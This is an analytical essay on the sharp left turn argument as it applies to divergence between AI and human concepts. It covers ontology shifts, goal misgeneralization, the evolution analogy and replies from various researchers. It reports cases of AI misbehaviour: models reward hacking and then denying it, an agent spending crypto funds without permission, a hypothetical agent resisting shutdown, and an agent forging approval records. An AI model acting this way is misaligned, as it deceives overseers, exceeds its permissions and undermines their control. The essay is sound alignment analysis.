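# The sharp left turn argument applied to concept divergence in AI

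## Concepts in AI systems and the sharp left turn

The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines the sharp left turn as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains as it trains, while the alignment properties that held at earlier stages fail to generalize with them. "Alignment" here roughly means that the system does what people want of it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named the scenario in 2022, and he expects capabilities to generalize further than alignment does.

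One version of the argument is about concepts. A system that behaves safely presumably makes certain distinctions, such as the one between harming people and merely inconveniencing them, in about the same way people do. But if its distinctions differed from people's only in cases it had not yet met, nobody could tell from its behaviour. The worry is that a rise in ability would lead the system into those cases. Judging that worry first requires some idea of what it means for an AI to have a concept.

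### Two senses of "concept"

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, even in humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main views, two of which matter here. On one view, a concept is an ability, so having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about them. On the other, a concept is a mental representation, an item inside the thinker that plays a part in thinking. Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer shows how a system could have an ability without a matching representation. It may make perfect sense to describe the computer as thinking that it should get its queen out early, although nothing in its program represents that rule. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, researchers on animal minds often use the word "concept" for responses that generalize across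 a category, which leaves open whether any representation drives those responses.

The ability sense of "concept" is easy to write down for an AI. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) treats an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that takes any piece of text relevant to the concept and returns 1 if it is a valid use and 0 if not. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. Exams work on people because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks that a haiku runs 5-8-5, for example, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few good questions will expose the error. A language model may misunderstand in ways no human would, and then correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands the concept. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of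 the time. Where the definition was right, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example, and they misclassified examples a little over half as often as random guessing would. Those models are old and the numbers will have changed, but the framework still applies. Its weakness here is that it assumes a single $f^*$. This works for haikus, but people disagree about where consent begins and ends, so "the human concept" of consent is more like a set of similar functions.

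Finding a concept in the representation sense requires looking inside the network. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers call a direction in the space of these numbers a "feature" if it tracks some entity or property. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe the best-known case, a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages. It reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present, so it did not track bridges or landmarks in general. The feature also affected the model's behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered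 that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

For safety, the last test matters most, because an internal pattern might correlate with harm but have no effect on the model's behavior. Correlation can also mislead in comparisons between models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models with different architectures may have similar internal geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

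### Same answers, different insides

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still represent what they compute differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's output for every possible input. One network draws a skull, and users of the website Picbreeder bred it by choosing images they liked. The researchers then trained a second network with the same architecture to copy the picture, starting from random weights and using the standard method, gradient descent. The two skulls look identical. In the first network, the symmetry of the face appears early, and one weight controls something recognizable, such as how far the mouth opens. The second network builds the two halves of the face separately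 and reaches symmetry only at the output, and changing almost any of its weights wrecks the face.

These are toy networks, and nobody has shown that large language models resemble the copy. But the example shows that testing can't always reveal an internal difference, even when it covers every input. Here the difference shows only when something changes the weights, as further training does.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, approach the question mathematically. They consider models that assign a vector $\mathbf{f}(x)$ to each input and a vector $\mathbf{g}(y)$ to each possible output, and then set

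$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{f}(x)^\top \mathbf{g}(y)\big).$$

Language models that predict the next word have this form. Under a mild condition (the vectors must span the whole space), two such models that give exactly the same probabilities everywhere have the same input vectors up to an invertible linear map. This need not hold when the probabilities are only close. Nielsen and colleagues build a pair of models by shuffling which vector belongs to which output, moving the input vectors to match, and then steadily lengthening the output vectors. Both models assign ever higher probability to the same answers, so the measured gap between their predictions shrinks towards zero, but their input vectors stay as unrelated as before. The team saw something similar in ordinary image classifiers that performed about equally well. In synthetic experiments, however, wider networks were more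 alike, so scale may help. The theorem also covers only the final vector before the output, and two networks can reach the same final vector through different computations.

How different two networks are also depends on the level of detail at which we describe them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes small networks that learn addition on a clock face (8 + 6 = 2) using two distinct algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both are low-level variants of one abstract procedure. Both descriptions can be right, but the more useful one for questions about safety is the one that better predicts what the network will do in cases it was not trained on.

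### World models, ontologies and shifts

Concepts come in systems. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes human concepts as the building blocks of the mental models people use to understand and navigate their surroundings. Likewise, an AI's *world model* is what it has learned about how its environment works, which it uses to predict and plan. Its *ontology* is the set of concepts the world model uses to describe the world. An *ontology shift* is a change in that set, in which old concepts are redefined, split, merged or dropped.

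Such a shift is harmless unless a goal depends on one of the old concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent is given quantum physics, its new world model may contain no atoms in the old sense. The agent would then predict better than before, but its goal would be undefined because it is stated in concepts that the new model lacks. This problem is called an *ontological crisis*.

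De Blanc's proposed repair is to translate the goal into the new ontology. If $U$ assigns a value to each state in the old ontology, and a map $\phi$ takes each new state back to old ones, then $U \circ \phi$ assigns values to the new states. He chose $\phi$ so that either model could replace the other in making predictions, and tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor of four squares and then learns that there are five. The map matched the ends of the two corridors, so the goal was preserved. But it sent the middle square of the five about half to the old second square and half to the old third. If the goal had been to stand on the second square, the agent would now give about half credit for standing in the middle. Whether a goal is preserved therefore depends on which concept it used. De Blanc's agent has a goal written out by hand, which today's language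 models do not, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

A *distribution shift* is a change in the situations an AI system faces rather than in its concepts. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes it as systematic differences between training and testing situations. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learns to collect a coin that always sits in the same place in a video game. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent still gets past the obstacles skilfully but runs to the wrong spot, even if nothing inside it has changed.

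The coin agent had what can be called a *hidden mismatch*, a difference between the AI's concept and the human one that has not affected behaviour in any situation met so far. In the notation above, $f$ and $f^*$ agree on every case to date but disagree on some others. Whether that disagreement matters depends on the system's *reachable situations*, those it can meet or bring about with its present abilities. A more able system can reach more situations, so a rise in ability can produce a distribution shift even if the outside world stays the same.

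### Possessing a concept and being guided by it

Even a system with the right concept can act on something else. A model might define consent flawlessly, sort a hundred difficult cases as a thoughtful person would, and explain each verdict. It would have the concept by any definition. But when given access to an email account and a task to finish, it might choose its actions based on whether anybody is likely to complain. Its correct answers about consent would then be poor evidence of how it behaves.

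*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) draws a related distinction by defining the failure as one in which the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, but its behaviour fits another goal. Improving the world model need not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner's measure of reward is biased, a better world model will make it plan more competently towards the wrong thing.

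In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the distance between what a model represents and what it does. They had gpt-oss-20b, a language model with openly available weights, navigate a small text maze with a key and a locked door. They used simple classifiers to decode the model's apparent beliefs from its activations, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The "belief-action gap" is the difference in value between the best move given the model's decoded beliefs and the move it made. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it reasoned. It persisted on steps where the classifiers decoded the state correctly, so missing information does not seem to explain it. In three cases the team highlights, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that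 direction.

The exact figures are uncertain. The inferred values predicted the model's own unreasoned moves only 29.2% of the time on held-out data, barely better than guessing among four directions, so some of the gap may be measurement error. The blocked moves are harder to attribute to such error, but there are only three of them, all in one maze.

Evidence from less artificial tasks supports the same conclusion. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) finds that open-weight models recognize a request as harmful but supply the guidance anyway 4% of the time for human trafficking and 79% of the time for surveillance. Whatever grasp of harm these models have governs their behaviour on trafficking but hardly affects it on surveillance. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring code but disavowed such cheating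 when asked about it.

Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a June 2026 incident in which an internal OpenAI model needed test currency for a task and found an account whose recovery phrase was public. The model considered whether spending the funds was ethical, reasoned that they were worthless and as good as abandoned, and spent them. OpenAI concluded that the model had substituted its judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission. That judgement was not unreasonable, since the currency has no monetary value, but the situation called for the concept of permission.

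An AI system can act badly because its concept of consent is wrong, or because the concept is accurate but doesn't affect what the system does. These failures can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. More examples of consent might correct a wrong concept but do nothing to make the system act on an accurate one.

### The thesis in three claims

In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong split the general sharp left turn thesis into three claims.

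1. Abilities generalize far. The system performs well in many domains for which nobody optimized it. The thesis needs this because nobody is going to train an AI specifically to disempower humanity, so the relevant skills would have to come from somewhere else.
2. Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during the transition, because the new system gets its ability in a new way or reaches a qualitatively higher level.
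3. People cannot intervene in time. Either they do not notice, because the change is too fast or they are not paying attention, or they notice and cannot make enough progress on alignment.

They add two optional sub-claims. The first is that abilities in different domains all generalize at the same time. The second is that they do so in a discrete *phase transition*, a change that is abrupt compared with the training before and after it. Either would raise the risk, but the thesis requires neither. It does require a *capability jump* in a looser sense, meaning a rise in ability across many tasks that is fast compared with the time people need to notice and respond. Ability can rise smoothly over training steps and still meet this definition.

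The main objection, the *continuity reply*, holds that if AI ability improves continuously, concepts will also change continuously and can therefore be corrected. Showing that progress is continuous would refute only a claim that the sharp left turn argument doesn't need. The reply still needs a separate argument that continuous change in concepts can be corrected.

The version about concepts gives the second claim a particular mechanism. A concept is *alignment-relevant* if safe behaviour depends on it. Examples are harm, consent, honesty and authorized scope. Training and testing check such a concept only in the situations they cover, so a technique can look successful as long as the system can reach only similar situations. Wider abilities then take the system beyond them. If that happens in small steps, each step might expose a few errors while they still do little harm, and people could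 correct them. A large step could expose many errors at once, in a system already able to do damage. As the two skulls illustrate, behaviour might also stay the same while something inside differs. People would then need an *early-warning signal*, a quantity that they can measure across *checkpoints* (saved copies of a model from different points in its training) and that changes before the behaviour does. If an AI's concepts differ from ours, will the difference show early and gradually enough for people to correct it?

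## The argument that a jump in ability exposes mismatched concepts

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky expect the difference to show too late. Yudkowsky gave his reasons in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the range of abilities a person has) will probably kill everyone. A month later, Soares named the sharp left turn in his essay *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022). Both write about goals rather than concepts, but most of the argument also applies to concepts because goals contain them. The goal "obey the operator", for example, contains the concepts of an operator and of obedience.

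### The argument in five premises

1. Training on enough varied tasks gives a system general skill at reasoning and planning, and this skill works in fields far outside its training.
2. Reality corrects false beliefs. A system that is wrong about the world makes wrong predictions, and training removes the error.
3. Nothing corrects a misplaced goal in the same way. A goal that fits every test so far produces no error signal, however badly it fits the cases to come.
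4. Tests before the jump therefore cannot tell the intended concept from a near copy that gives the same answers in every situation the system can reach.
5. The jump takes the system into situations where the two give different answers, and by then it is able enough to do damage and to resist correction.

If all five hold, a system can pass every test of its alignment and then fail at about the moment when failure becomes dangerous.

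Soares argues that skill generalizes, noting that humans reached the Moon even though their ancestors' survival never depended on building rockets. He compares good reasoning to an "attractor well", a valley that a ball will roll into from many starting points. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, just as arithmetic underlies many facts about bags of apples. Systems with different training should therefore end up reasoning in similar ways. Soares calls the goal of that reasoning a free parameter, meaning that the attractor doesn't determine it, and he sees no similarly strong attractor toward the goals people want.

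Yudkowsky draws the same contrast by saying that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions. There is something like a single right answer about what the environment is like, so a simple training process will push a system towards it. But many different goals are self-consistent, and training does not correct a goal that fits the test cases and fails elsewhere.

This contrast only partly holds for concepts, because reality does correct some of them. A system with a wrong concept of poison will mispredict who falls ill, and one with a wrong concept of consent will mispredict what people say, when they complain and how courts rule. So the pressure to predict well should improve the concept of consent that a system uses to predict people. But the system may make decisions using either that concept or something cruder, which this pressure would not improve. The argument therefore gives little reason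 to expect a very able AI to misunderstand consent, but more reason to worry that its decisions will not reflect what it understands, as already happened in the maze experiments of Okcu and colleagues.

One objection to the claim that nothing corrects misplaced goals comes from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, who have argued that alignment should generalize *further* than ability. As Byrnes (2025) summarizes their point in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, it is usually much easier to know what somebody wants than how to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. If training can give an AI human preferences at all, it can give it preferences about things nobody can do yet. Byrnes accepts this for an AI that is robustly motivated to be helpful, but he doubts whether that motivation would survive repeated changes in the AI's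 ideas and options.

Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI suspects that the space of possible goals is less open than Yudkowsky's contrast implies. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he imagines an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that best fits the training data is the wrong one, that the goal is to produce such videos. The intended hypothesis, that the goal is for actual people to be happy, fits a little worse but far better than any hypothesis about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, and a system with a good world model would find it without much trouble. The intended concept might then be second on a short list, and a little extra information could select it. Armstrong strongly believes this but says he has not proved it. If he is right, the free parameter has only a few plausible values, which would make the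 problem much easier.

The last objection appears in a follow-up essay in which Soares replies to imagined versions of his critics, warning that he may be misrepresenting them. His version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar argues that each correction during training teaches the system a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to achieve. With a good enough measure of success, developers could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares answers that much of the gain in ability will come from outside training. Modern people get most of their abilities from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and an AI could likewise improve by thinking and learning on its own, without being corrected. This reply seems right for any system that keeps learning after its developers stop correcting it, but it is much weaker where nearly all the gains come from training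 runs that also train for good behaviour.

Soares illustrates the claim about tests with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its staff train an AI in video games and simulations to pursue objectives that they describe in English. They train it to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for being shut down, and not to strip-mine in Minecraft. They also check its answers to moral dilemmas. Everything goes well, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities increase sharply. Its training to avoid a certain kind of bad reasoning carries over, since good reasoning is useful everywhere. Its training to accept shutdown does not, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal and the AI can now work this out for itself. The story illustrates the premise but gives no evidence for it, and it leaves out how hard OpenMind looked for problems. A company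 that only checked whether its AI behaved well in Minecraft would deserve less confidence than one that spent a year trying to trick it.

The essays do not claim that the problem is insoluble. According to *AGI Ruin*, people could solve everything on its list with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but they have to get it right in time and on the first attempt that matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has an online supplement that addresses objections. In the relevant chapter, they argue that you don't get what you train for, using the human taste for sweetness as one example. The sweet foods our ancestors ate contained energy, so a liking for sweetness had the same effect as a liking for energy. Chemists then made sucralose, which is very sweet but supplies practically no energy, and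 people happily ate it. In the argument's terms, sweetness is the near copy and energy is the original, and they diverged because people became able to make something that had not existed before.

### Fixed mismatches and ontology shifts

In the sucralose example, the available foods changed but the taste for sweetness did not. In other presentations of the sharp left turn, the concept itself changes. People often conflate these two arguments.

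In the *fixed-mismatch version*, a hidden mismatch stays the same, but the AI becomes able to reach new situations where it matters. In the *ontology-shift version*, the AI's original concept may have been fine, but the AI changes the categories it uses to model the world, and the concept has no clear counterpart among the new ones.

*AGI Ruin* supports the fixed-mismatch version. Its passage about reality hitting back describes a goal that fits one range of test cases and fails on a wider one, which can happen without any change inside the system. Soares's July essay mostly fits this version too. He writes that when capabilities leap forward, the alignment properties "are revealed to be shallow", which suggests that they were shallow all along. But he also says that gaining ability tends to *break* alignment properties, and a later review on the AI Alignment Forum says that readers keep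 missing this part. According to the review, a network in training may at first be a loose collection of heuristics that together pursue some goal, while training pushes it towards greater ability. That process could replace the goal as well as expose it, so it doesn't fit neatly into either version.

Soares's follow-up essay comes closer to the ontology-shift version. It discusses a proposal to train a second system to report what an AI knows, so that people could catch dangerous thoughts early. Soares compares this to reading mammals' brain scans throughout their evolution. In his example, researchers decode the visual cortex and learn to tell what an animal is looking at. Then one primate invents an internal language and abstract mathematics, and the scanner is of little use for reading its thoughts about topology. An AI's concepts might become unreadable just as suddenly.

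This argument is strictly about legibility, since the researchers would be lost even if the primate's old concepts were intact underneath the new ones. Soares addresses the concepts more directly when he compares two goals, making diamonds and telling the truth. A diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice, and he thinks nobody knows how to give an AI even the goal of making diamonds in a way that survives the jump in ability. Truth-telling is harder because it depends on what the operators understand and on which translations of the AI's foreign concepts count as manipulation. Consent, harm and authorization are much more like truth than diamond in this respect. Soares sees some promise in John Wentworth's hypothesis that the world itself determines which concepts are useful. If so, an alien mind would share many of our concepts, and people could hope to track a concept in an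 AI while the ontology around it changed. Soares doubts the hypothesis but thinks it addresses the right problem.

Armstrong supports the ontology-shift version most directly. He uses *model splintering* for what happens when the concepts underlying a goal break down, and *concept extrapolation* for extending those concepts beyond that point. Applying these ideas to the sharp left turn, he argues that gaining ability means changing one's world model, and that if the model changes while the goal keeps its old, naive definition, the result will go "hideously wrong".

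Armstrong's examples from physics show that concepts can break in different ways when theories change. Energy as understood before relativity has one obvious successor, but temperature has at least two, the modern physical quantity, which concerns how energy changes with entropy, and the feeling of hot and cold that neuroscientists study. Armstrong also sketches a way to compare a new ontology with an old one. A world model gives probabilities for the values of its features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. If a new model describes the gas as bouncing atoms, one can translate its probabilities back into the old terms. If the probabilities match, the new model only refines the old one. They might differ because the atoms are of several kinds and the ideal gas laws no longer quite hold. In that case, the old model contained errors, and a goal that relied on it may need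 repair. Armstrong thinks the formalism may be too general, since it is easy to construct cases in which extrapolation succeeds and cases in which it fails.

He also resists drawing a sharp line between the two versions, and sees a car in an unfamiliar colour and a new theory of physics as ends of one continuum. He may well be right about the mathematics, but the difference still matters for detecting problems. A fixed mismatch exists before the jump, so a clever test or a good enough inspection of the system's internals could find it. With an ontology shift, there may be nothing to find beforehand, because the AI's concept and the human one could agree completely until the shift.

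### Approval and the record of approval

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers and must not make risky changes unless the operator approves. In training, it could have learned the concept of the operator approving a change, or the concept of an approval being logged under the operator's name. In ordinary operation, an approval is logged exactly when the operator gives one, so the agent acts the same way whichever concept it learned.

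Imagine that testers check 3,000 independent cases and the concepts agree in all of them. If the concepts really disagree in a fraction $p$ of such cases, the chance of seeing no disagreement is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This chance falls below 5% once

$$p > 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001,$$

so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the concepts disagree in at most about 0.1% of cases. That is a good result, but it applies only to cases drawn from the same distribution as the tests. It also does nothing to show which of the two concepts the agent has, since either one would have passed.

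Now suppose the agent becomes more able, while its concept stays the same as on the day it passed. It can write to the log itself, act through other people's accounts, or persuade a tired assistant to click a button. Suppose also that the two concepts differ in 5% of these newly reachable situations. Over 10,000 decisions in such situations, the expected number of divergences is $10{,}000 \times 0.05 = 500$, give or take about 40. Anyone who assumed the 0.1% bound still held would have expected at most ten.

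Some of the 500 would be harmless. If the operator approves aloud and nobody records it, an agent guided by the log waits when it could have acted. The dangerous cases are those where the log has an entry but the operator never approved. A company is likely to overlook these, because a manager who wants to know whether the agent had permission will probably check the log. An overseer who relies on the same near copy as the agent cannot see the mismatch, however many dangerous cases there are.

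The numbers are invented, and the example shows only that a fixed mismatch *can* do this. Much depends on how quickly the new situations arrive. If a share $w$ of the agent's decisions falls in them, 10,000 decisions produce about $500w$ divergences from that source, or five when $w$ is 1%. If someone checks the decisions against what the operator actually wants and investigates those five, the company can fix the problem while it is small. If $w$ rises from zero to nearly one within a week, the company faces hundreds of cases before anyone has investigated the first.

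A better test would separate the two concepts on purpose. A tester could put a forged approval in the log of a sandboxed system, make sure the agent has evidence that it is forged, and see whether the agent goes ahead. The company would learn more from a handful of these tests than it did from the 3,000 ordinary cases. The tests are hard to think of, and an example from Armstrong shows how many there may be. In it, a classifier learns to distinguish images of two handwritten zeros, one above the other, from images of two ones arranged the same way. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but the classifier could also sort the images by the upper left curve of one zero, or by any of hundreds of other fragments. Which of these matter depends on which ones later stop occurring together. "Approval" must have fragments of its own, such as an active login by the operator,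 a message in her usual style, or the absence of a complaint within a day, and forged log entries test for only one of them.

Armstrong proposes instead that the system find the splits itself. In his toy case, an AI earns reward for labeled images, in which smiling faces carry the word "happy" and other faces carry "sad". Later it gains the power to change the text, so it can put "happy" on a face that isn't smiling. His group published a benchmark in which the system should notice that the face and the word no longer match, then produce several candidates for what its reward might mean. A server agent built on this principle would notice that it can now write the log entries itself, and would ask whether the company cared about the entries or what they record. The design is sensible, but it works only for splits that the agent recognizes.

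The example also has an ontology-shift version. Suppose the agent becomes so good at modelling the operator that it can predict what she would say now, what she would say after an hour's thought, and how her answer would depend on the wording of the request. "The operator approves" could now mean any of several things that had always gone together. More testing would not settle which one the agent should follow, because the operator herself has never had to choose. There is no right answer until somebody extends the human concept. Armstrong thinks people can do this tolerably well, and points to the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. But that extension took well over a century, and an AI in the middle of a capability jump might act before people had extended the concept it needed.

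### What the evolution analogy says about concepts

Both 2022 essays rely on the same analogy. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success at passing on their genes through their own children or relatives. Early humans had no concept of fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment this was enough to pass on their genes. Their descendants eventually became able to understand fitness and to eat for its sake, but instead of pursuing it, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

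The analogy with human evolution counts against the hope that an AI will start to avoid harm once it understands harm well enough. It is much weaker evidence about whether the AI's concept of harm will be wrong. Humans started with no concept of fitness, rather than a subtly wrong one, and acquiring an accurate one changed little about what they wanted. Soares likewise says that the cleverer people who reflect on their own minds are keen to have more accurate beliefs, but hardly anyone is keen to replace a love of good meals with fitness calculations.

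AI developers also have an advantage over selection, which could not attach behaviour to a concept that no ancestor had. Language models pick up concepts of harm and consent from human writing, so training can try to attach the system's behaviour to these existing concepts. Paul Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a closer comparison, since breeders choose deliberately and can check the results, and he thinks that humans bred for friendliness might quite plausibly have turned out friendly. Soares would not be much reassured by the early presence of these concepts. He notes that chimps follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but that this gives no reason to think an enhanced chimp would be quicker to give up its hunger drive.

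Pope (2023), in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*, disputes a different part of the analogy. He argues that human abilities jumped because humans got around a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die because genes carry very little of it to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on what they had learned, which made progress vastly faster. AI training has no comparable bottleneck, so Pope sees no reason to expect a comparable leap.

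A critic on Twitter replied that many species teach their young or otherwise pass on knowledge outside the genes, yet only humans made a rapid jump in ability. If so, only humans have crossed some threshold, and nobody has explained what causes it. Pope disputes the claim about other species. Either way, his objection is to the speed of the human jump. A slower jump could still expose a fixed mismatch, although people would have more time to deal with it.

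Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and he rebuilds the analogy without it. In his version, a demigod called Ev designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar. She tested the design in Africa, was satisfied, and left. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, birth control, and people taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them. Ev represents the programmers, and a human lifetime of learning represents an AI's training.

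The humans caused the distribution shift themselves by having new ideas, which gave them new options, which led to further ideas. Byrnes breaks this process into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them, and he thinks Pope's account of culture covers only the first. The process works in any orderly universe because people can use experiments and consistency checks to learn which ideas are true, but they can't use them to learn whether Ev would have liked an outcome.

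This is a better analogy for concept divergence because it explains where the new situations come from. An AI that can invent things will meet cases that did not exist when it was tested. The analogy also covers both versions of the argument. A taste for sugar that meets ice cream is a fixed mismatch. But Byrnes also asks how Ev would react if humans replaced their DNA with an artificial, cancer-proof molecule, which he calls XNA. Ev may never have thought about whether she wanted humans to spread DNA or any molecule that does the same job, and her original design would have been the same in either case. Here the designer's own concept doesn't settle the new case, just as the operator's concept of approval didn't.

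It is also unclear how badly Ev's design has failed. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have both argued that humans remain fairly well aligned with evolution, since they haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day spread across the galaxy. Byrnes replies that the answer depends on which goals one imagines for Ev, and that we can be more confident that humans would have surprised her. That is a fair reading but a weaker one, because a designer can be surprised by an outcome she welcomes. The argument needs surprises that are bad and that come too late to undo.

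The most important difference between Ev and a modern AI company is that Ev went away, while the company can keep supervising its AI. Byrnes concedes that close supervision "really changes the mental image", but he is mostly pessimistic about whether people can keep up with an AI that keeps learning new things. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, but he expects people to squander the time. His view that publicly available models did not yet accumulate ideas to any significant degree dates from January 2025, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

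### Would a well-aimed model protect its own goals?

Another reply accepts the jump but argues that the AI would preserve its own goals. Almost any agent has a reason to do this, because a future version with other goals would work for something else. In *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022), Thane Ruthenis applied this reasoning and argued that genetic fitness was never humans' own goal, so their failure to maximize it tells us little about whether an AI would keep its goals. The things humans did care about survived the rise of civilization, and humans try to protect them from future change. Ruthenis argued that an AI with a good goal would protect it too, and would work out what the goal "really means" in new terms when its ontology changed.

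Readers questioned whether human values had survived. One pointed out that people burned cats for entertainment 500 years ago, and that anyone who lists love and laughter as lasting values has picked them because they lasted. Another thought that most apparent differences in values are different strategies for reaching the same goals, such as safety and life satisfaction. Ruthenis said in the discussion that he no longer holds the claim quite so strongly.

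In November 2022, the four researchers who had split the sharp left turn thesis into three claims turned this kind of reply into a plan. Before the jump, developers would search for a model that has beneficial goals and can reason about them. They would start again whenever they saw signs of bad goals or deception, or of an approaching jump in a model that was not yet aligned. With some human help, the model they found would then protect its goals through the jump, or it might decline to make the jump if it foresaw harm to its goals. The plan requires the model to reflect on its goals before it becomes a powerful planner. The researchers find this plausible because many people who plan poorly can still predict that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers.

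They list ways the plan could fail. For example, the model might overlook a subtle change in its own goals. Preserving a good goal might also require a deep understanding of what people want, which the model may acquire only during the jump.

A commenter objected that the plan guards against the wrong danger, because in a sharp left turn the system keeps its old goals and those goals generalize in ways people would not want. On this view, doing what people wanted was never the best way to satisfy those goals, and only looked like it while the system was weak. The objection is decisive for the fixed-mismatch version of the problem. An agent whose goal is a recorded approval will still forge the record even if it preserves that goal perfectly through any number of upgrades.

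One of the four replied that she counts generalizing a goal correctly as part of preserving it, and that a model that really aimed to be helpful would want feedback about how to extend its goals when its ontology shifted. This is the best part of the plan, and it directly addresses the ontology-shift version of the argument. An agent that finds several new concepts that could replace "the operator approves" could ask the operator which one she meant. But it would have to notice that the concept had split. It would also need a sound enough concept of asking to put the question fairly, when its new skill would let it word the question to get whatever answer it liked.

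Another commenter doubted that an early model could have beneficial goals at all, because an AI cannot have the goal of human flourishing before it understands "human" and "flourishing". At most it has a proxy for that goal. On this view the important question is whether goals *stay* safe as understanding grows, and even a crude goal might be enough. A trading bot that maximizes money could be safe if it came to see money as only a proxy for people's ability to satisfy their preferences. A third reader asked what would make the bot prefer the preferences to the money once it could tell them apart. Nobody in the exchange gave a good answer. The evolution analogy suggests that recognizing a proxy is not enough to make an agent abandon it, since people know why their taste for sweetness evolved and still have it.

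### What would count against the argument

The argument predicts that AI systems will behave well until the jump, so it is hard to refute by pointing to good behaviour before then. Soares raises the charge of unfalsifiability himself. He denies that he is planning to ignore evidence, and says he is naming in advance some findings he would not count so that nobody can later present them as refutations. For example, if language models learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, he takes that as little evidence either way. He admits it is an "inconvenient property" of his view that most of the advance evidence he expects is already in, so people who were sceptical in 2022 will probably remain sceptical until it is too late.

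He could change his mind in time if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his picture of the jump, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He does not name the thresholds and only hopes he would recognize them. Full superintelligence without a left turn would also convince him, but too late for his opinion to matter much.

This answer is honest but not very usable, because systems have become far more able since July 2022 and a reader of the essay can't tell whether they have passed one of his thresholds. The claims about concepts are easier to test. If fixed mismatches are common, testers who stage situations just beyond a system's present reach should keep finding new divergences, even while the system still passes the old tests. If they looked hard after each gain in ability and found fewer and fewer, that would count against the fixed-mismatch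 version. The ontology-shift version implies that concepts researchers could once read inside the system will split, move or become unreadable as its ability rises. Researchers can look for that by comparing checkpoints, without waiting for superintelligence.

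## The reply that gradual progress brings gradual concept change

Many researchers doubt the argument because they expect AI systems to keep improving a little at a time, without a jump in ability. In that case, many intermediate systems will come between today's AI and anything able to do catastrophic damage, and people can learn from the intermediate systems' mistakes.

The continuity reply extends this inference to concepts. If AI concepts change as gradually as abilities do, intermediate systems will have small mismatches with human concepts. People will notice these mismatches while they do little harm, and can correct them before the next system arrives.

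### Steps and steep slopes

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit gave the best-known statement of this reply in *Continuity Assumptions*, published in June 2022, the same month as Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He compares two cliffs. One is a true step, a function that jumps from one value to another with nothing in between. The other is a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance, but it passes through every value on the way up.

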